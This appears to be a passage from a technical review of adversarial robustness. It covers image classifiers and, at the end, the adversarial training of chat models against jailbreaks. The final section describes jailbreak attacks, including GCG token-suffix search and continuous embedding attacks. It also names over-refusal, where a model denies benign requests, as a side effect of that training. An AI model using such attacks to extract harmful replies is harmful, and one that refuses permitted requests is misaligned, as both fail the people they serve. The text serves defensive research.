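The mathematical results on the two sides don't contradict each other, because they start from different premises, most importantly about the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues and Kumano assume that part of the evidence for the correct class is too weak to survive an attack. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are well separated, which they have shown only for samples. People recognise objects accurately and are rarely fooled by small alterations, which suggests that robustness need not reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore brittle features. If so, matching the clean accuracy of the best ordinary networks may require features that people don't use.

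The budget determines how much of that evidence the adversary can overturn. Almost everyone would agree that a small enough budget barely reduces clean accuracy, and at 0.1 on MNIST the loss is close to zero. The dispute is about whether 8/255 is small for photographs. It is small compared with the distance between classes, which is the standard Yang and colleagues use. Tsipras and colleagues instead compare it with the strength of the weakest useful features, which nobody has measured for a natural distribution of photographs.

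Nakkiran and Morris and colleagues argue that a flexible enough classifier avoids most of the loss in accuracy. This also depends on the data distribution. A flexible classifier can undo the attack when the weak features take only two values, but no classifier can when those features have normally distributed noise.

The premise about the amount of data is the easiest to test. Raghunathan and colleagues' account implies that the gap in clean accuracy should shrink towards zero as data grow, while Tsipras and colleagues' account and Kumano's imply that it should level off above zero.

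## Experiments that separate an impossible demand from a failed search

When training collapses, the loss ends at ln K whether no reachable weights beat a constant answer or such weights exist and gradient descent missed them. To tell these cases apart, researchers can change how the network is trained while keeping the data, the architecture and the final perturbation budget the same. If any of these training methods produces a network with a worst-case loss below ln K, the constant classifier was not the best solution available.

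A successful search shows that the demand can be met, but if every route fails, the right one may simply not have been tried. A success also counts only if the attack used to measure it comes close to the maximum possible loss. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network for a budget of 0.5, the loss on altered training images fell to 0.6. When they repeated the training with 200 small PGD steps instead of 25 large ones, the loss ended at 1.2. Both figures must be too low, because an adversary with that budget can turn every digit grey and force a loss of about 2.30.

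### Raising the budget gradually

Liu and colleagues tested two budget schedules, which raise ε during training. If d is the number of passes through the data so far and D is the length of the warm-up, the schedules are

linear: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

cosine: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · (1 − cos(πd/D))/2

Training caps the budget given by the formula at the target. On MNIST the target was 0.4 and both schedules started at zero, with an ε_max of 0.8 for the linear schedule and 0.6 for the cosine one. A quarter of the way through the warm-up, the linear budget is 0.2 and the cosine budget is about 0.09. The linear schedule reaches 0.4 at the halfway point and the cosine schedule at about 61%. Once the budget reaches the target, the rest is ordinary PGD training at that budget.

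The table shows test errors as percentages, so lower is better. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. VGG is an older convolutional design.

| Network | Schedule | Clean error | PGD used in training | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Constant | 1.56 | 8.58 | 15.18 | 19.58 |
| | Cosine | 1.08 | 6.64 | 14.36 | 16.78 |
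| | Linear | 1.06 | 6.69 | 13.91 | 17.05 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Constant | 28.25 | 56.22 | 58.18 | 54.37 |
| | Cosine | 25.06 | 56.06 | 57.83 | 53.95 |
| | Linear | 23.56 | 56.09 | 57.74 | 53.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | Constant | 18.62 | 55.00 | 57.26 | 50.59 |
| | Cosine | 18.43 | 53.95 | 56.16 | 49.60 |
| | Linear | 18.55 | 53.46 | 55.69 | 49.66 |

On MNIST, both schedules cut clean error by about a third. They also cut the error under Square Attack, the strongest of these attacks on MNIST, by more than two points, well outside the variation between runs. The improvement under APGD is within that variation. On CIFAR-10, the residual network gained one to two points of robustness and almost no clean accuracy, while VGG gained up to five points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Smaller gains are unsurprising at 8/255, where training at a constant budget already leaves the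 initial plateau.

None of the constant-budget runs in the table collapsed, so the table shows only that a schedule can improve a working network. The narrow MNIST networks that failed at a constant budget of 0.4 but learned with a schedule are a better test. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison at the learning rate that worked best for the constant budget, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the failures.

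Liu and colleagues also reset the budget and the learning rate twice during CIFAR-10 training, saved a network at the end of each period, and combined the predictions of all three. This reduced the residual network's error under PGD to 48.6%. The same procedure with a constant budget gave 49.0%, so almost all of the extra robustness came from resetting the learning rate and combining networks.

### Why a learning-rate warm-up is not enough

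The schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did. At low rates they sped up training, and at high rates they kept it from diverging. The benefit might therefore come entirely from a gentle start, in which case raising the learning rate gradually would work just as well.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a constant budget of 0.4, raising the learning rate from zero over the first ten passes through the data. They ran each setting five times. With a final rate of 0.0001, the networks were less robust than those trained with a budget schedule. With final rates of 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge.

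A low learning rate makes the steps smaller but doesn't change the loss surface. At the full budget, the gradients near the starting weights are still small, and the adversary still favours inactive units. When the warm-up ends, the network may have moved very little, and it then takes large steps on the same surface. A small budget changes the surface, so the network can learn to tell the digits apart before the adversary is strong. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the learning rate rose for only ten passes, while the budget rose for at least half the run.

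The mixed results at the higher rates are also evidence of a failed search. Runs with the same settings differ only in random details such as starting weights and image order, so if one run succeeds, good weights exist for all of them.

### Starting from a robust network

The networks that Shaeiri and colleagues started from robust weights also did well on test images. Their MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3 and then for five passes at 0.4, had 90% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack at 0.4, while a network trained only at 0.3 had 15%. A network they trained from random weights, with a budget that rose by 0.01 per pass, reached 91%. All three had 98% clean accuracy.

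Their failed runs from random weights at a constant 0.4 had included batches of 16 to 10,000 images and an 18-layer residual network, but none had used an Adam learning rate as low as the one that worked for Liu and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network for 150 passes at a budget of 8/255 and then for five passes at a larger one. The table shows percentage accuracy, again under 200 steps of PGD.

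| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Five passes at 16/255 almost doubled accuracy at that budget but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The result at 32/255 is much less convincing. The 16% accuracy there is only slightly better than the 10% a constant classifier would get. Shaeiri and colleagues did not try their stronger attacks on this network, so a better attack could remove the difference.

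A robust start isn't always necessary on CIFAR-10, since Addepalli and colleagues trained directly at 16/255 without a collapse. They also retested the fine-tuning method, after adjusting each method to give about 80% clean accuracy:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 79.38 | 48.68 | 25.43 |
| PGD training with fine-tuning | 80.68 | 49.52 | 25.13 |
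| AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 |
| AWP with fine-tuning | 80.18 | 49.69 | 27.04 |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference to either method. It mainly rescues runs that would otherwise fail and does little for runs that already work.

Results with gradual budgets on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Addepalli and colleagues trained successfully up to 16/255 with a rising budget. They held it at a quarter of the maximum for the first quarter of training, which they say builds robustness faster, and then raised it steadily to keep training stable. Their method has many other parts, so its success doesn't show that this schedule would have worked in Shaeiri's experiments.

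### Small networks cut from large ones

A small network that collapses may be too small to be robust. Pruning can test this. A researcher trains a large network against the adversary, removes most of it, and checks whether the small network that remains is robust.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment on MNIST in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* Their smallest network had the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' smallest. Ordinary training gave it 98.25% clean accuracy and no robustness. Adversarial training from scratch gave it 11.35% accuracy on both clean and attacked digits. Ones make up exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network was almost certainly classifying every image as a one.

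To obtain a robust network of the same size, they started with one four times as wide and pruned it during adversarial training:

1. Keep a second copy of each layer's weights, in which only the permitted number of filters are nonzero.
2. Train the full network on PGD examples, with a penalty for differing from the copy.
3. Update the copy from the trained weights by keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the others to zero.
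4. Repeat until the two sets of weights agree, so that removing the zeroed filters changes very little.

The pruned network had 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% robust accuracy. Starting with a network eight times as wide worked even better.

A small network can represent a good solution even when training from scratch doesn't find it. Ye and colleagues say that the smallest network lacks the capacity for strong robustness, but their own pruned network is robust at the same size. When they gave a small network the starting weights of the corresponding part of the large one and trained it alone, it still failed to become both accurate and robust. The large network's extra filters seem to matter during training, perhaps because a wide layer is less likely to die completely.

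Liu and colleagues' results suggest that small robust networks can be trained without pruning, which Ye and colleagues concluded was essential. Networks two and four times as wide as Ye's smallest failed at a constant budget of 0.4, but a budget schedule alone was enough to train them. It is less clear whether a schedule would also work for the smallest network.

Pruning alone does not reliably make networks robust. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, found that pruning lowered robustness in some experiments and raised it in others. There was more evidence that it raised robustness, but all the studies showing this retrained the network after pruning, and none reported results against PGD. The review concludes that skipping the retraining badly weakens robustness. Ye and colleagues' network is probably robust because they trained it adversarially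 throughout the pruning.

### Budgets too large for any network

The demand does become impossible at some budget. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial budgets of 32/255, 127/255 and 255/255. Clean accuracy never rose above 10% at the two largest budgets.

No training method could have done much better at these budgets. At 127/255, the adversary can turn any photograph without a pure white pixel into the same grey image, and at 255/255 it can turn any photograph into any other.

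Hayes reports no such failure at 32/255. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes can be perturbed into the same image at a budget of about 27/255, so a budget of 32/255 creates some real conflicts, but probably few. Addepalli and colleagues also note that attacks of this size often change what a person sees, so the original label may no longer be correct. They consider robustness at 32/255 practically irrelevant.

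The uncertain cases lie between 16/255 and 32/255. Ding and colleagues' PGD run at 24/255 ended with accuracy close to chance. Shaeiri and colleagues' network trained for 32/255 had 24% accuracy at 16/255 and 16% at 32/255, so its accuracy at 24/255 should be between 16% and 24%. If that accuracy is real, a network can do better than a constant answer on this data at 24/255. However, the two groups used different networks, and the margin over chance is small.

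### A linear classifier that learns under any budget

Hayes also found a case where training seems to succeed at an impossible budget. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input x is normally distributed around yμ. A linear classifier with a single weight θ predicts the sign of θx. Every positive θ gives the same predictions, which are the most accurate possible. Hayes uses a linear loss, −yθx, which becomes −yθx + ε|θ| under attack.

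With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent changes θ on average by

- η(μ + ε) if θ is negative
- −η(ε − μ) if θ is positive

If ε is smaller than μ, the weight θ rises whether it is negative or positive, and ends up positive. If ε is larger than μ, the weight moves towards zero from both sides, but the upward steps are larger than the downward ones. With μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a negative weight rises by 1.25 and a positive weight falls by only 0.25. After each rise, the weight takes about five steps to become negative again, so it is positive five-sixths of the time.

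In the long run the average change must be zero, which means that θ is positive for a share

1/2 + μ/(2ε)

of the steps. At ε = 20μ this is 52.5%. Hayes's run at that budget ended with 84.06% accuracy, close to the maximum of 84.13%, but a run stopped at a random step would have the wrong sign almost half the time.

Hayes also used inputs with 100 features and three losses. At budgets of up to four times the class mean, clean accuracy reached 100% after about ten passes. At ten times the mean, it averaged 80–90% with the linear and cross-entropy losses but swung between 0% and 100% with the hinge loss.

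This is consistent with the theory of collapse. When ε exceeds μ, the average worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, so the constant classifier is still the best solution. Gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping around that point instead of settling there. The classifier is accurate because even a tiny positive weight gives the right sign, but its outputs are nearly constant. With cross-entropy, a weight of 0.001 and an input of 1 give the correct class a probability of 0.50025, and the loss is almost exactly ln 2.

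The classifier isn't robust either, and Hayes doesn't claim it is. With μ = 1, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 1.5, its accuracy under attack is 31%, worse than the 50% a constant answer would get. So high clean accuracy after training at a large budget doesn't show that a network has met the demand. An 18-layer network is unlikely to benefit from the same accident, because its gradients almost vanish when the weights in all its layers are close to zero.

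### Certified training

Some methods, such as interval bound propagation, train against an adversary stronger than any real one. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network that must contain that value whatever the adversary does within the budget. It starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel x and works through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its minimum and every input with a negative weight is at its maximum, and highest when these are reversed.

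At the last layer, the method computes the cross-entropy from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. No allowed alteration can produce a higher loss. If the correct class still has the highest of these scores, the network's answer is certified, meaning no attack within the budget can change it.

The bound can be far too pessimistic because it treats values that depend on the same pixel as if the adversary could set them separately. Suppose that two hidden units both copy an input of x = 1, and that the margin in favour of the correct class is twice the first unit minus the second. The true margin is 2x − x = x, so at a budget of 0.4 it never falls below 0.6. Interval bounds combine the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second and give

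2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2

The true worst-case loss is 0.44, but the bound gives 0.80, which is above the 0.69 loss of a constant two-class model. Training on the bound would shrink these weights towards zero even though no allowed alteration causes an error. A collapse in certified training may therefore mean only that the bound is loose.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses a weighted average of the ordinary loss, with weight κ, and the loss from the bounds, with weight 1 − κ. Training starts with κ = 1 and slowly reduces it, which the paper found gives higher clean accuracy. Training also starts with ε = 0 and slowly raises it to the target, which the paper calls "necessary".

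The growth of the ranges helps explain why. If each input to a unit is uncertain by r, the unit's sum is uncertain by r times the total of its absolute weights. In a newly initialised layer with 1,000 inputs and typical weights of about 0.03, this total is around 25, so the uncertainty grows about 25-fold while the signal stays about the same size. Each layer multiplies the uncertainty again, although ReLU units cut off part of the range. After a few layers, the ranges contain almost no information about the image.

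A run that started at the full budget would therefore begin with a very large loss. The quickest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights, which pushes the network towards a constant output before it has learned anything. At ε = 0 the ranges have no width, so training is ordinary. Increasing ε slowly from there gives the network time to tighten its ranges while keeping what it has learned.

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) lowers κ from 1 to 1/2 while raising ε, and reports that training is sensitive to both schedules. Finding the right schedules for a new data set can take extensive experiments. The 2018 paper also reports that training with a larger final budget than the one used in testing can produce robust models that generalise better.

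## How far more data, larger models and more compute close the gap

If robust networks lose clean accuracy because they have too little data or are too small, they should lose less with more data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the best place to check, because researchers have competed on it since 2017 and AutoAttack gives them a common test. The starting point is Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which has 87.3% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) reports that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04%.

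### Extra photographs

The simplest experiment adds data and changes little else. Gowal and colleagues used PGD to train a 28-layer wide residual network with 36 million parameters, with and without 500,000 extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93% and, as already described, robust accuracy by nearly eight points. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 82.74% to 88.36%. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a clean accuracy of 94.78% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. For PGD training, the extra images therefore recovered more than half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

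Carmon and colleagues assembled these photographs in 2019 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection without reliable labels, and used robust self-training to learn from them. Gowal and colleagues drew half of every batch from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra photographs.

The table shows the main steps from 2019 to 2024, with accuracies in percentages and sizes in millions of parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the two 2021 networks, and the 2023 network comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The size of the last network is an estimate from shallower networks of the same width.

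| Year and main change | Size | Added images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, unlabelled photographs | 36 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020, larger network and tuned training | 267 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020, the same with more data | 267 | Photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021, new data augmentation | 267 | Photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2021, the same with generated images | 267 | Generated | 88.54 | 64.20 |
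| 2023, better generated images | 267 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024, size chosen by a scaling law | 79 | 300 million generated | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| 2024, more compute | About 365 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Even without extra images, the record under AutoAttack rose from 44.04% to 61.10%, as Huang reports. Early stopping, larger networks, better augmentation and better architectures all contributed. But clean accuracy still depends a lot on data. Of the two networks from 2020, which were the same size, the one trained with extra photographs was almost six points more accurate on clean images and almost nine points more robust.

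### Generated images

Photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 are limited in number, so researchers began to generate images with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues' network had almost four points lower clean accuracy with generated images than with photographs. By 2023 the generators had improved so much that a network of the same size did better with generated images than any earlier network had with photographs. RobustBench lists 50 million generated images for that network, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

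Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed the 2023 recipe of training with TRADES on ten-step PGD examples and averaging the network's weights. For their most accurate networks, they mixed one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones. A network trained only on generated images reached 93.27% accuracy on clean images, about the same as the 2023 record holder, and 71.7% under AutoAttack, a point higher.

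It is surprising that generated images help, because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns only from photographs that the classifier could also train on. A plausible explanation is that the generated images fill in the space between the training images, where correct classification matters much more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In spring 2026, the larger of Bartoldson and colleagues' two networks in the table still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. The same network with MeanSparse, an added operator that suppresses small variations in internal features, ranked second. MeanSparse raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, which would be a record, but it also produces misleading gradients. An attack that replaces the operator with a smoother function when computing gradients reduces accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

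On ImageNet, a much larger set of detailed photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard budget is only 4/255. The best entry Croce and colleagues list is MIMIR Swin-L, a large transformer with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the 2023 method still leads RobustBench, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

Some entries with slightly lower robustness have much higher clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point below. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. If these robust accuracies hold up, a single robust network loses much more clean accuracy than its robustness requires.

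### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues added the quality of the generated images to the formula, measured by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. They varied the quality by changing the generator and the number of denoising steps. With the same generator, five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and 20 steps gave 1.82. Their best generator reached 1.65.

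They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID, their main formula amounts to

L = A/Nᵖ + B(1 + F)ˢ/D^q + E(1 + F)ᵗ

The loss L combines clean and robust performance, as in TRADES. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third is a floor that only better images can lower. The team fitted the constants in two stages:

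1. Fit A, B, E, p and q to 40 runs with images from the best generator, covering eight network sizes and five amounts of data.
2. Hold those constants fixed, and fit s and t to runs with three sets of images of other qualities.

The formula then accurately predicted the losses on two further sets of images that had played no part in the fit.

It also gives the best way to use a fixed amount of compute, which Bartoldson and colleagues count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. With good images, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so with 100 times as much compute, the network should be about ten times as large and train on about ten times as many images. With the worst images, a larger share of the compute should go to the network, because additional poor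 images help less.

By this standard, the 2023 network was too large for its training data. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and gained about a point of robust accuracy while losing 0.14 points of clean accuracy. This result is better evidence for the formula than how well it fits the data, because it tested the formula's recommendation on new runs.

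### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited parameters, images and compute, the first two terms vanish, leaving a fitted floor of 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the floor of 0.48 into a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

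A prediction this far beyond the data depends heavily on the equation chosen. The largest run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the human-level estimate extrapolates by more than nine orders of magnitude. A second formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of more data, gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images.

The loss floor isn't a rate of unavoidable errors, because the training labels gave the correct class a probability of only about 0.91. A network that matched them perfectly on every attacked image would still have a cross-entropy of about 0.09. The team therefore had to convert losses to accuracies in a separate step, and this too is an extrapolation, because no network had reached even 75% accuracy. The resulting accuracy ceiling applies to wide residual networks trained with this recipe, and a different architecture or training method could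 have a different ceiling.

### People and the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, to find out whether the ceiling reflects a flaw in the test. Three members of the research team classified each attacked image and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions too.

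On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

The researchers then tried to identify images that no longer showed the labelled class. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants (one of which was GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The remaining images showed no clear object.

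So even at 8/255, the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. A network that kept the original label on all 727 images would score higher than people do, but only through the excessive robustness that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images. If so, networks may lose some of their clean accuracy because they train on wrong labels.

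However, invalid images explain little of the gap between the best network and people, which is about 17 points with or without them. Removing them raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The human estimate is rough. It comes from only three researchers, who know the subject and so aren't a typical sample. They also misclassified some unaltered images, so perhaps around three of the ten points separating them from a perfect score on the attacked images have nothing to do with the adversary. The attack targeted the network, so the study doesn't measure how people would do against images designed to fool them.

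These limits make the agreement between the two ceilings less convincing. The human figure depends on which network the attack targeted, and earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often. Attacking a network near the predicted ceiling might therefore produce different images, with a larger share of them invalid.

### VanillaBench

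None of this yet says how much clean accuracy robust networks give up, because most papers on robustness don't report what a comparable ordinary network achieves. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplies that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The benchmark pairs each model with several ordinary ("vanilla") references:

- The best, the median and the median of the top ten ordinary models on the public leaderboards of Papers with Code, with and without models that used extra data.
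- The best ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's year.
- An ordinary model with the same architecture, or with a related one if nobody has published a figure for the exact design.

The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy from the ordinary model to the robust one, in percentage points. The second CIFAR-10 row uses a limit on the Euclidean length of the alteration, which is a weaker threat.

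| Data set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Cost against best | Cost against median | Cost against same or related architecture | Cost against same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
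| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

These averages include old models, but the ten most robust models in each group are also less accurate than the best ordinary model. The average gap is 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13.06 points on ImageNet and 21.21 points on CIFAR-100.

As Bunzel points out, a robust model's clean accuracy of 84% could mean a loss of two points or ten, depending on the ordinary model's score. Rising clean accuracy can likewise overstate how much the gap has closed. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose by almost 15 points between 2019 and 2024. The best ordinary model also improved, so the gap shrank by only about 11 points, from 25 to just under 14.

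The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself. The 91.0% reference on ImageNet comes from CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of outside images. CoCa's score is also listed as the best result without extra data, so the filter meant to exclude such models evidently failed. Bunzel acknowledges that the leaderboard's labels for extra data may be unreliable.

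Comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture is fairer, but it can understate the accuracy lost to robustness. No published accuracy exists for an ordinary version of the 267-million-parameter network that many leading methods use. Bunzel substitutes a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy, which is lower than the 96.0% listed for the 36-million-parameter design. On ImageNet, the reference accuracies come from original training recipes even where improved ones exist. Many of the strongest robust networks also trained on millions of generated images, while their ordinary counterparts had only the standard training set.

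VanillaBench also takes its robust accuracies from AutoAttack alone. It therefore ranks MeanSparse models as the most robust in all four groups and lists the ImageNet one at 62.12%, while Croce and colleagues list the same model at 58.92%. This affects which models count among the ten most robust, but not the drops in clean accuracy shown in the table.

### Fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained network

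A cheaper route to robustness starts from a network that someone has already trained on a large set of ordinary images. Adversarial fine-tuning then adapts it to a new data set under attack. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, propose changing only about 5% of the weights. They had noticed that during adversarial training of an 85-million-parameter transformer on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total size of the gradients. Their method works like this:

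1. Train the network adversarially for one pass through the data, and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, searching only the main layers of a transformer.
3. Continue adversarial training, but update only those weights and leave the rest at their pretrained values.

LoRA is the usual way to save memory. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table compares the methods on the same transformer with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each pair shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentages.

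| Data set | Clean accuracy before adversarial training | All weights | LoRA | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94 | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

Updating the selected weights preserves almost all the robustness of full training, while LoRA loses most of it on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, updating the selected weights gave 44.41% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 25.36% for the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on clean images and 11.92% for a random 5%. But only about 56% of the selected weights would still be chosen after ten passes, so a selection that changed during training might do better.

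Compared with updating every weight, the method cut peak memory use from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Training time on a single graphics card barely changed, from 4.86 to 4.84 hours, because the method still computes every gradient. Wang and colleagues expect larger savings on larger networks.

The method does little to reduce the loss of accuracy. Although the network keeps 95% of its original weights, it lost almost 14 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than with full training. With TRADES it did slightly better than full training, at 87.00% clean accuracy against 86.24%. Robust accuracy is also more than 30 points below the CIFAR-10 record. Pretraining on ordinary images is evidently no substitute for adversarial training on hundreds of millions of images.

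### What the compute has bought

From 2017 to 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 74%, and the clean accuracy of the most robust networks rose from 87.3% to 93.7%. Their clean accuracy was about eight points below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training, and is now one and a half points below it. It is still almost six points below that of the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%.

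By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, their best network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly 250 times as many as the 6 × 10¹⁸ or so that Gowal and colleagues' small network with extra photographs would have taken. Its robust accuracy was about 15 points higher, and its clean accuracy less than three points higher. Robust accuracy is still lower on harder data sets, at 43% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on ImageNet, where the allowed perturbations were half as large.

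These results support the view that much of the drop in accuracy is avoidable, since more data and better training have removed a large part of it, but they don't show that the rest will disappear. The scaling law predicts a mixture of clean and robust loss, so it doesn't directly predict the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary training. Measuring that gap properly would require training ordinary and robust networks of the same design on the same generated images, and increasing the number of images for both. If the gap levelled off above zero, it would still be worth trying larger networks and different training methods before concluding that the drop is inherent.

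## Adversarial training of language models and over-refusal

A language model that refuses every request is the counterpart of the constant classifier. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers write prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get harmful answers anyway. Adversarial training makes a model harder to jailbreak, but it can cause over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign.

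### Attacks on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. An adversary can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel, because tokens are discrete. Researchers often let the adversary add a fixed number of tokens to the prompt instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token additions.

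An attack on an image classifier usually only needs to cause any wrong answer, but an attack on a chat model usually aims for a particular harmful reply, so it minimises the loss on that reply.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which trains a model against an automated token search called GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculated in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that R2D2 runs the model 2,565 times to produce a single adversarial example. One update of the weights took 26 minutes on one graphics card.

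Xhonneux and colleagues instead attack the embeddings, the vectors that a language model first converts tokens into. Their method, CAT, lets the adversary move every embedding in the prompt by a small distance, which for one model was 5% of the average embedding length. Ten steps of PGD are enough to search this space. An update takes 3.2 seconds, and the whole training run needs about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2's.

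An altered embedding usually matches no real token, so robustness to these attacks might not carry over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value implies that they compared only four models. Their control provides better evidence, because the same kind of fine-tuning without an adversary gave almost no protection against GCG.

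### The training objective

Let x be a harmful request, s a safe reply and h a harmful one. Let u be an ordinary request and v a useful answer to it. R2D2 and CAT both use an objective with three terms:

min over θ of E[ −a ln p(s | x + δ) + b ln p(h | x + δ) ] + c E[ −ln p(v | u) ]

Here p(s | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives reply s to the altered request, and δ is the allowed alteration that makes h most probable. The term with weight a, the toward term, raises the probability of the safe reply. The term with weight b, the away term, lowers that of the harmful reply. The term with weight c preserves the model's usefulness on ordinary requests. One step of CAT works like this:

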